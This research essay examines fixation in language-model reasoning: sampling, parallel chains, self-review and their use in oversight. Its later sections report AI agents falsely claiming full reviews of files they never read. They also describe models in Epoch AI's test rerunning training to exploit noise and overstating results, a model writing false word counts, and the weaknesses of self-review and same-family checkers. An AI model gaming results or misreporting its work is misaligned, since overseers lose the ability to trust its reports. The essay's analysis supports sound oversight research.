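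A simple model shows why the delay should help. Suppose the error in each guess consists of a lasting bias $b$, which the person brings to the question every time, and a part that varies from guess to guess with variance $\tau^2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the varying parts of the two guesses, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \tau^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

For example, let $b^2$ and $\tau^2$ both be 50, so a single guess has an expected squared error of 100. If the second guess comes immediately and stays close to the first, with $\rho = 0.8$, averaging the two lowers the error only to 95. If three weeks of forgetting reduce $\rho$ to 0.2, averaging lowers the error to 80. But averaging more guesses from the same person cannot bring it below 50, because they all share the same bias.

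A model can produce a second sample immediately, without any influence from the first, so $\rho$ is zero. Its weights don't change between samples, so the bias $b$ remains. A second sample is therefore more like a second guess from someone who has completely forgotten their first than like another person's opinion. Another person has had different experiences and may not share the bias. The closest equivalent to another person is a model with different training, but even that model may share many of the first one's habits, because developers often train on similar text.

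### What eight attempts can do

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%.$$

If training has made the chance zero, eight attempts are as useless as one. You can't tell these situations apart from a model's average score. In all the invented cases below, for example, the model solves 10% of problems on its first attempt.

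| How the 10% average arises | Problems with a right answer among eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Every problem has a 10% chance | 57% |
| Half have a 20% chance and half have none | 42% |
| One in ten always succeeds and the rest never do | 10% |

The chance is rarely exactly zero in the network itself, because the network gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. But the software that picks tokens often excludes unlikely ones. With a common setting called top-p at 0.95, it keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. If the right approach has to begin with a word that has a 3% probability, and more likely words already fill the 95%, restarting will never produce it, though a different sampling setting might.

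A model can also reach the right answer in one of its attempts without giving it as its final answer. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and the model chooses its answer by vote, breaking ties at random. The vote picks the right answer only about 0.3% of the time if all the wrong attempts agree, and about 23% of the time if they all give different answers. Both figures are far below the 57% chance that at least one attempt is right. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use the term "identifiability gap" for the difference between the answers a model can produce and those it can pick out. They argue that a vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, after which more samples can only increase the model's confidence in a mistake.

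So a shared habit damages repeated sampling twice over. It makes right answers rarer, and it makes the wrong ones agree.

### Parallel chains

Wen and colleagues built ParaThinker to avoid early lock-in by training a model to write several reasoning chains in parallel. Each chain starts with a special marker that steers it in a different direction, and no chain can draw on the others while the model is writing them. As soon as one chain finishes, the software stops them all, and the model answers using everything it has written.

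Wen's team trained two models this way on 6,200 problems with six solutions each. The table compares their average scores on four mathematics benchmarks with those of the original models.

| | One chain of up to 128,000 tokens | Vote among eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens | ParaThinker with eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 49.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| 7B model | 68.9% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

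Ordinary voting, which needs no special training, accounts for 10.6 of the 13.4 points that ParaThinker gains with the small model and 7.5 of the 8.1 with the larger one. Wen and colleagues report that ParaThinker beats voting by an average of 4.3 points with the small model and 2.0 with the larger, but those averages include votes between only two chains. When two chains disagree, the vote comes down to a random choice, so it does no better than a single chain.

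The parallel format seems to matter, at least for the small model. In a control experiment, the team trained that model on the same solutions one at a time, and its single-chain scores fell slightly. This shows that the extra solutions in the training data weren't responsible for the gain.

The comparison with a single chain is less fair than it looks, because the eight chains together may have used several times as many tokens. Both approaches had a limit of 128,000 tokens, but a single chain stops when the model has finished, which may be long before the limit. As in the team's AIME test, raising the limit on one chain barely helped (the small model scored 49.2% with 16,000 tokens), but the results don't show how the two approaches would compare if they used the same number of tokens.

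### Equal numbers of tokens

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured the tokens each method used. The study tested small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 school mathematics problems and 150 competition problems. It compared each method with repeated sampling, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is taken as final. The number of samples was set so that both used the same number of tokens on average.

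In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and ten results were reliably worse. All ten came from methods in which the model inspects its own work. In one of them, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. The 7B model scored 66.7% on the competition problems with Self-Refine, compared with 73.0% with repeated sampling using the same amount of compute.

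Mirzaei's figures also suggest that Self-Refine did poorly because rewriting rarely changed whether an answer was right. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it used about five or six times as many tokens as a single ordinary chain but had exactly the same accuracy. In the sixth, its accuracy was lower. The model may have corrected and spoiled equal numbers of answers each time, but that is a less likely explanation for five exact ties.

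In another test, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked the one it thought best. Mirzaei compared this pick with the most common answer among the same eight solutions, so any difference comes from how the answer was chosen rather than from the attempts.

| | Model picks the best | Most common answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, competition mathematics | 46.7% | 58.0% |
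| 3B, school mathematics | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, competition mathematics | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, school mathematics | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, competition mathematics | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did better than letting the model choose in every row, though at 7B the differences are small enough to be chance. Mirzaei writes that the gap shrinks steadily as models get larger, but on competition problems it first grows from 11.3 to 17.3 points. The smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time, so at least some of the poor choices had nothing to do with fixation on an idea.

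These models had no training in long reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models, which Kang's team found to be more selective in changing their answers. But reasoning models still use tokens on reflection. If a third of each chain comes after the first answer, stopping there would allow twelve chains for the same number of tokens as eight full ones. This would improve accuracy only if the four extra votes added more than the reflection did, and nobody has yet made Mirzaei's comparison with a large reasoning model.

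### Messages from other attempts

A person who is stuck can also ask someone else. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces a similar method for models, called LeaP. The model runs several reasoning chains on the same question and, every few thousand tokens, writes a summary of each chain in at most 256 tokens. Each chain then continues with a few of the others' summaries added to its prefix. Unlike a restart, this keeps the earlier work.

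*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) begins by measuring the effect of a bad start. For each model, the team took ten wrong answers to AIME questions that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15% of each answer, and had the model continue from each opening 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than without the fixed start. As with ParaThinker's prefix test, any solver would lose some accuracy, but the size of the drop suggests that these openings matter considerably. LeaP reduced the drop for DeepSeek's 14B distilled model from 19.9 points to 7.8.

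In another test, LeaP's messages raised accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% even though all 16 chains on each question began with the first 30% of a failed attempt. The useful messages must have come mostly from chains that were recovering by themselves. If each chain has a 28.8% chance of ending up right, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of four messages comes from a chain that will. The real figure will vary from question to question, and a chain that gets a good message still has to recognise it.

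LeaP looks less impressive when compared with a simple vote. When a chain receives messages, its accuracy also depends on the work of all the chains that sent them, so a fair comparison should count that work. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems, 70 questions in total.

| DeepSeek distilled model | One chain alone | One chain with messages | Vote of 32 separate chains | Vote of 32 chains with messages |
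|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

For all three models, voting among chains that never communicated was more accurate than a single chain with messages. Adding messages to the vote changed the result by only one or two questions out of 70, and lowered it for the smallest model. So the messages seem mostly to move individual chains to an answer the group would have chosen anyway. That could still be useful for an essay or a software project, which has no short answer to vote on. Training the models to use messages better raised the 7B model's score with voting to 65.6%, compared with 57.8% for a version trained on ordinary solutions from the same larger model.

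If stuck chains mainly need an unfamiliar idea, messages from very different chains should help much more than messages from similar ones. The paper reports that different messages clearly did better, but with four messages per chain, the advantage was 2.8 points for the 7B model, 0.3 for the 14B model and 1.0 for QwQ-32B. This is weak evidence that stuck chains mainly need unfamiliar ideas.

The messages also had less influence later on. At 8,000 tokens, 18% of QwQ-32B's chains changed direction after receiving messages, but only 6% did at 24,000. This drop is consistent with entrenchment, but the chains still running at 24,000 tokens are mostly those on harder questions, so it may reflect which chains remain rather than any chain becoming more fixed. In a test with only one exchange of messages, the 14B model did best when the exchange came at 4,000 tokens (69.5%) and worst when it came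 near 12,000 (65.3%). Later messages in that test also left the model less room to use them, because each chain had a limit of 16,384 tokens.

Human groups may have a related weakness. According to *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems*, groups usually solve problems and remember things better than individuals do, but their better memory could hold them back once they are fixated. Chains that exchange messages can also pass on mistakes. Mirzaei tested a method in which three copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. It scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below repeated sampling at equal cost in all four settings, although no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

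### Warnings and examples

As a warning, Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before they reached the critical problems. Fewer of them then used the long rule, but many still did.

The closest counterpart to what frees people from mental set is inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning chain. This removed most of the blind spot in the ordinary models Tsui tested, but when Shi inserted a similar sentence into the chains of reasoning models, they often still didn't look at the picture again.

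Luchins's warning gave people new reason to suspect they were missing something. "Wait" gives a reasoning model much less reason to, because the model often writes the word before confirming a right answer. Luchins's warning was also always appropriate, since a shorter method was available. A fair test of warnings, for people or models, should include problems on which the first approach is best and count how often the warning leads the solver to abandon it.

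Specific instructions can work better than general ones. In 1984, the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but their evaluations were less biased when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The closest counterpart for models is a prompt that makes them consider a different answer or strategy, like the one Chen and colleagues used for reflection.

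Considering the opposite requires the solver to know what the opposite is. Anyone can imagine a study of the death penalty reaching the other conclusion. But in Luchins's extinction problem, the person would have to consider A − C, the method they haven't thought of. The remedy is therefore better suited to a model that favors one of two known answers than to a model that can think of only one method.

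Examples can also cause fixation. Smith and Beda define design fixation as sticking to examples in creative design. In the 1991 work they cite, Jansson and Smith showed some designers an example before asking for their own designs, and those designers tended to repeat its features, including its flaws. The counterpart for a model is an example in the prompt, and a restart would not remove its influence unless someone also edited the prompt.

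### What feedback adds

Hints and outside feedback seem to be the easiest remedies to transfer, since a person and a model can be given the same sentence. But feedback can improve results without freeing the solver from fixation. Suppose the earlier model, with its 10% chance of success per attempt, can make up to eight fresh attempts while a program reports only whether each answer is right. It now ends with the right answer 57% of the time, compared with between 0.3% and 23% when it had to vote. The program only removes the need to choose among the attempts, each of which is as likely to fail as before.

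To find out whether feedback breaks a set, researchers would have to compare the model's next attempt after feedback with a fresh attempt made without it. If the model succeeds 30% of the time after being told its answer is wrong, but only 10% of the time when it starts fresh, the feedback has changed how it approaches the problem. If both rates are 10%, the feedback has only determined when the model stops trying.

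A hint that contains part of the solution can help even people who aren't fixated. "Try subtracting the third jar from the first" would help a person who had practised the long rule, but it would also help someone who had never seen such a problem. The benefit is evidence of fixation only if the hint helps practised solvers more than unpractised ones. With models, researchers could give the same hint to a chain already committed to a wrong approach and to a fresh one. If the hint helps the committed chain more, it has probably undone an effect of the prefix.

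### Separating the prefix from the weights

Suppose that after a particular wrong step, a model reaches the right answer 10% of the time if it continues its chain and 40% of the time if it starts again with the same prompt. The 30-point difference measures how much the wrong start lowers the model's success rate. Suppose also that fresh chains succeed 75% of the time when the software makes them begin with a different word. The extra 35 points come from approaches that the model can carry out but rarely begins, so this part of the set lies in the weights or the prompt. Editing the prompt, for instance by removing a worked example, can show which.

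The other 25% of attempts are harder to classify, because the model may lack the ability or may have a set that the new first word didn't break. Nguyen's first-word tests showed that failing to solve a problem in ordinary sampling doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

For this comparison, researchers should choose the wrong step without knowing how its chain ended, to avoid the bias in ParaThinker's prefix test. They should also calculate the results separately for each problem. If restarts always solve half the problems and never solve the other half, the average is 50%, but the prefix can be the source of the mental set only in the half that restarts solve.

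It also takes many attempts to show that a model's chance of solving a question is close to zero. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* calls a question very hard if the model failed it in all 32 ordinary attempts. It reports that LeaP solved some of these questions and suggests that LeaP can solve problems that were previously out of reach. But a model with a 2% chance per attempt fails 32 times in a row more than half the time, and even a 9% chance is compatible with 32 straight failures at the usual 95% level. Since the team chose these questions for their score of zero, another 32 ordinary attempts could only have matched or raised that score. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

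The two classic human experiments give different results on this test. The chess masters' set behaved as if it were held in the prefix, because removing the smothered mate was enough to free them. In the water-jar experiment, the extinction problem was already a fresh start, and many students with long practice still failed it. They had carried the set over from earlier problems, so restarting the extinction problem would probably not have helped. A model with that kind of set needs a changed prompt, different training or outside information.

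## What follows for oversight that asks models to reconsider

Much of the oversight of AI systems depends on a second look at a model's work. Users ask a model whether it is sure. Developers have a model criticise and revise a draft before they release it, or give the draft to another copy of the model. People also rely on a model's report of what it did, or read its reasoning chain for signs of care. Earlier experiments cast doubt on the assumptions behind each of these practices.

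| Practice | What it assumes | A result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "are you sure?" | Doubt changes wrong answers more readily than right ones | In Huang's test, GPT-3.5 abandoned at least half of its right answers to commonsense questions after one review |
| Critique and revision before release | The critique finds faults that the first attempt missed | In Mirzaei's test, three rounds of criticism and rewriting left accuracy unchanged in five of six cases |
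| Review by another copy | The copy doesn't share the error | In Tsui's test, models caught only 4% to 11% of their own uncorrected errors when a user's message contained them |
| The model's report on its own work | The model can tell what it did, and reports it | Bilalić's chess players sincerely described a search that they were hardly making |
| People reading the chain | Words about checking accompany a real check | In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang's team read, the model rechecked its work without noticing that it was solving the wrong problem |

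Asking a model to think more can help with the honest errors that fixation produces, in which the model gives its best answer and is wrong. It does little about concealment, in which the model leaves out information its user would want, because the model already has that information.

### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. When it reviews them, it corrects 12 of the wrong answers but changes 9 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 97 wrong. These rates are illustrative, though a 12% correction rate is within the range of minimum rates that Kang's data imply for reasoning models.

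An overseer may care less about the total than about how reliable an answer is once the model has confirmed it. Here the model confirms 891 right answers and 88 wrong ones, so 9.0% of the answers it confirms are wrong, one percentage point less than the 10% before the review. A separate check that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right answers would do much better. It would pass 855 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so only 3.4% of the answers it passed would be wrong.

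Both results come from the same formula. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong at first, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the check changes or flags, and $f$ the share of right answers that it changes or flags, the odds that a passed answer is wrong are

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

The second fraction is 0.89 for the model's own review and 0.32 for the separate check. If it were 1, an answer that passed the check would be no more likely to be right than before. The formula doesn't depend on who does the checking, so a model that changed 70% of its own wrong answers and 5% of its right ones would give confirmations as informative as those from the separate check. The next table shows how the results vary with the rates, assuming every wrong answer the model changes becomes right.

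| Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Wrong afterwards, out of 1,000 | Wrong among answers the model stood by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 97 | 9.0% |
| 12% | 3% | 115 | 9.2% |
| 30% | 1% | 79 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 59 | 5.3% |
| 70% | 5% | 75 | 3.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 420 | 10.0% |

Raising the spoiling rate from 1% to 3% turns a small gain into a loss but hardly affects how much a confirmation lowers the chance of error. That depends mostly on the share of its wrong answers the model changes. It has to change about half of them for the error rate among confirmed answers to be half the original rate.

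Starting accuracy matters too, as it did for GPT-4 in Huang's test. If only ten of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a model with a correction rate of 12% and a spoiling rate of 1% corrects about one and spoils about ten, which nearly doubles the number of errors. A review step that helped an older model can therefore lower the accuracy of a newer, more accurate one, unless the newer model is also more selective about which answers it changes.

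An answer the model changes is much more informative than one it confirms. In the original example, the model changes 21 answers, 12 of which (57%) were wrong at first. If a person settles those 21 cases correctly instead of accepting the model's new answers, the review removes 12 errors rather than 3, leaving 88 wrong answers instead of 97.

The last row of the table describes a model that changes its answer when doubted, whether or not it was right. This is less of a problem than it used to be. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classify the tendency to abandon right answers when challenged as expired, which means that at most a fifth of the original effect remains in the newest models, although it can still be strong in individual ones. But an overseer also needs a model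 to give up wrong answers. A model that never changed any answer would pass this test perfectly, yet an overseer could learn nothing from its confirmations.

### Reviewers that make the same mistake

A checker that catches 70% of errors in general may catch far fewer of the errors that a particular model makes. The worst case is a checker that is a copy of that model, because even with a fresh context it has the same weights. A habit from training that produced the wrong answer can also lead the copy to accept that answer.

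The closest measurement comes from Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 100 trivia questions to two models from different families and drew three more answers to each question from the same model. One model made nine errors, and all three extra answers agreed with four of them. The other made eight, and all three agreed with two. An overseer who trusted unanimous answers would have passed six of the 17 errors, or 35%, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. The models also weren't shown their first answers when they produced the extra ones, and a copy that reviews a finished answer could be more inclined to agree with it.

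Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked better. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model had stated higher confidence in the right one about 95% of the time, while agreement among samples ranked the pair correctly 77% to 79% of the time. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of the same answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8.

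Using a different model doesn't remove shared errors either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and measured how often two models both accept a false one. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share they both accept is

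$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues mostly measured errors with probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

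We can apply these correlations to the worked example by treating each wrong answer as a false claim that the first model accepted. We assume that the first model accepts 30% of all false claims and that the checker still wrongly flags 5% of right answers.

| False claims the checker accepts | Correlation with the first model's errors | First model's errors caught | Wrong among answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
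| 30% | 0 (independent) | 70% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 0.26 (different families) | 52% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 0.36 (same family) | 45% | 6.1% |
| 15% | 0.36 (same family) | 65% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1 (identical errors) | 0% | 10.5% |

In this example, a more accurate checker from the same family beats an equally accurate one from another family. The real measurements are consistent with this. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second kind of probe, the order reversed (8.4% and 8.9%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a checker's family is a poor guide to how good it will be. Gorbett's team didn't test copies of one model. They also expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing, as a reviewer does, than when both judge a fixed list of claims.

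A stronger checker has a drawback, because accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across several datasets. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The questions may partly explain this, since those that good models still miss are likely to be the most misleading or to have a mistake in the answer key.

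Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. The agreement needn't come from shared training, since an attractive wrong option might mislead people in the same way. Whatever the cause, when models make the same mistake, the overseer loses the warning that disagreement would have given.

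The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is also the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Two forecasters who both give a 70% chance to an event that then doesn't happen make identical errors, even if 70% was the best possible estimate. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects all the models' errors.

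Copies may have another weakness as reviewers, because language models used as judges tend to prefer their own output. Queen and Zou classify this as one of only three findings that have grown stronger in newer models.

Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett's team paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and showed models the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those answers look exactly like confident right ones. After the team corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the case. A fixated model's errors could easily be among those missed, since reasoning from a false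 premise often gives consistent answers.

### Words about a check

Readers often take "let me double-check" in a reasoning chain as a sign of care. The phrase is evidence of a right answer only if it appears more often in chains that end in right answers than in chains that end in wrong ones. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the phrase appears in 90% of the chains with right answers and 85% of those with wrong answers. Seeing the phrase then lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to about 9.5%. In practice it might raise that chance, since Ding's team found more of these words in wrong answers than in right ones.

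Writing "Let me double-check" also takes only a few tokens, while rereading a long file takes thousands. A reader should therefore look for a step whose result could have contradicted the answer, such as comparing what the trader paid and received in the earlier watch puzzle.

When models act through software tools, as agents, overseers can compare the checks an agent claims to have made with a record of what it opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code small enough for each model to read in full. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

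The final response was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In 52.8%, the model explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, the model falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and covered every file in only 366. Even if it also claimed a full review in all 366, only 47% of those claims would have been true.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. So in this test, users mainly needed to know whether the agent had read the material, and the agent's own account was a poor guide to that.

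Giving part of the work to other agents didn't make the reports more honest. Coverage improved when six of the models had to delegate, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though that figure covers only severe cases. Checking whether the final product works won't catch every false report, because an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed or changed (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026).

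### Epoch AI's research test

An agent that works for days on a research problem has many chances to get stuck on a bad idea. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test that may look like evidence of this (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen.

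Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

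The transcripts suggest that both models repeated almost the same run to exploit noise. They recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can look like fixation, but a fixated researcher repeats an experiment because they believe the idea is good. Owen and Bye leave open how far the models' behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

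Their summary also doesn't report how many different ideas each model tried, or whether a fresh start would have produced a better one, so it can't show whether the models stayed with one approach too long. In its only example of a model changing course, Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, tried to implement that method but gave up after several negative experiments. That looks more like abandoning a good idea too early than like fixation.

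The false reports in Epoch AI's test are closer to concealment than to honest error. Asking Fable 5 to reconsider its results would have given it no new information, because it had already written down what was wrong with them. Smyth's results are harder to classify because, although each agent had the record of opened files in its context, the researchers deliberately made no judgment about intent.

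### Training a model to report its own faults

Since 2025, several teams have trained models to admit faults in a separate output. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession listing what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

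In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the true counts differ. Its confession states that the letter didn't meet the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats in its answer might still confess. If an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. Lying about the trick afterwards might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can usually prove a confession by pointing to the trick. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing gets more reward than lying. OpenAI tested this by training both the answers and the confessions against a weak judge. The answers increasingly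 fooled the judge, but the model came to confess nearly every time it had broken the rules.

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

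Nearly all of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. A fixated model doesn't realise its mistake either, so the 4.4% is a poor guide to how often a model would report an error caused by fixation. The true rate of missed errors is probably much higher. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

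The model writes its confession with access to everything it computed for the answer. Barak's team hope this makes confessions more accurate, but they haven't tested it. It seems likely to help with deliberate shortcuts, because the evidence of the shortcut is already in the model's context. But after an honest mistake, the model judges its answer with the misleading reasoning still in that context.

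An earlier method deals with factual mistakes more directly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 385 school-level questions, each paired once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A user then asks whether the previous answer was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. The equal split is useful because a model can't succeed by always admitting an error. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and a strong model would already recognize most of them as false. The training teaches it to admit such errors, which is easier than finding a mistake in an answer it still treats as true.

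*Split Personality Training* (2026) places the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves. But the reporter still has to judge the main model's text, and it shares most of its weights with the main model.

Asking for a separate report without any training seems to achieve less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) found that when a model had to produce a record along with its answer, the record repeated the answer's account. Asking models about their general tendencies is no better. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of how they would behave correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

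### The case for asking anyway

Review can be worthwhile even if it corrects few errors, because it costs so little. In the worked example, it removes three errors from 1,000 answers. At two cents per review, that is less than $7 per error removed, a low price if the errors are medical or financial. The example may also understate how well the best models do, since their correction rates on easy problems can be several times higher.

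The weak results also come mostly from the least favourable setting, in which a model rereads its own chain without any new information. A reviewer with a fresh context at least doesn't have the earlier reasoning in front of it. In Shi's picture test, the largest reasoning model was most accurate when its context contained no earlier reasoning. The reviewer should answer the question before it sees the first answer, so that the first answer can't influence its own. The overseer can then focus on cases where the two answers disagree. This procedure still misses errors that every fresh attempt would repeat.

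Outside evidence can help with the errors that copies of a model share. A compiler, a laboratory measurement or a log of opened files isn't based on the model's training text, so its errors are unlikely to coincide with the model's. A stronger model can also help, mainly because it is right more often. People are another independent source, but they have their own fixations and may adopt the model's premise if they read its argument first.

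Overseers can measure whether a particular review works before they rely on it. They need questions with known answers, the model's own right and wrong answers to them, and the same review prompt for both. They need right answers in the high hundreds because a model that changes 1% of them to wrong ones will change only about one in a hundred, which is too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate. That difference can decide whether the review does more good than harm.
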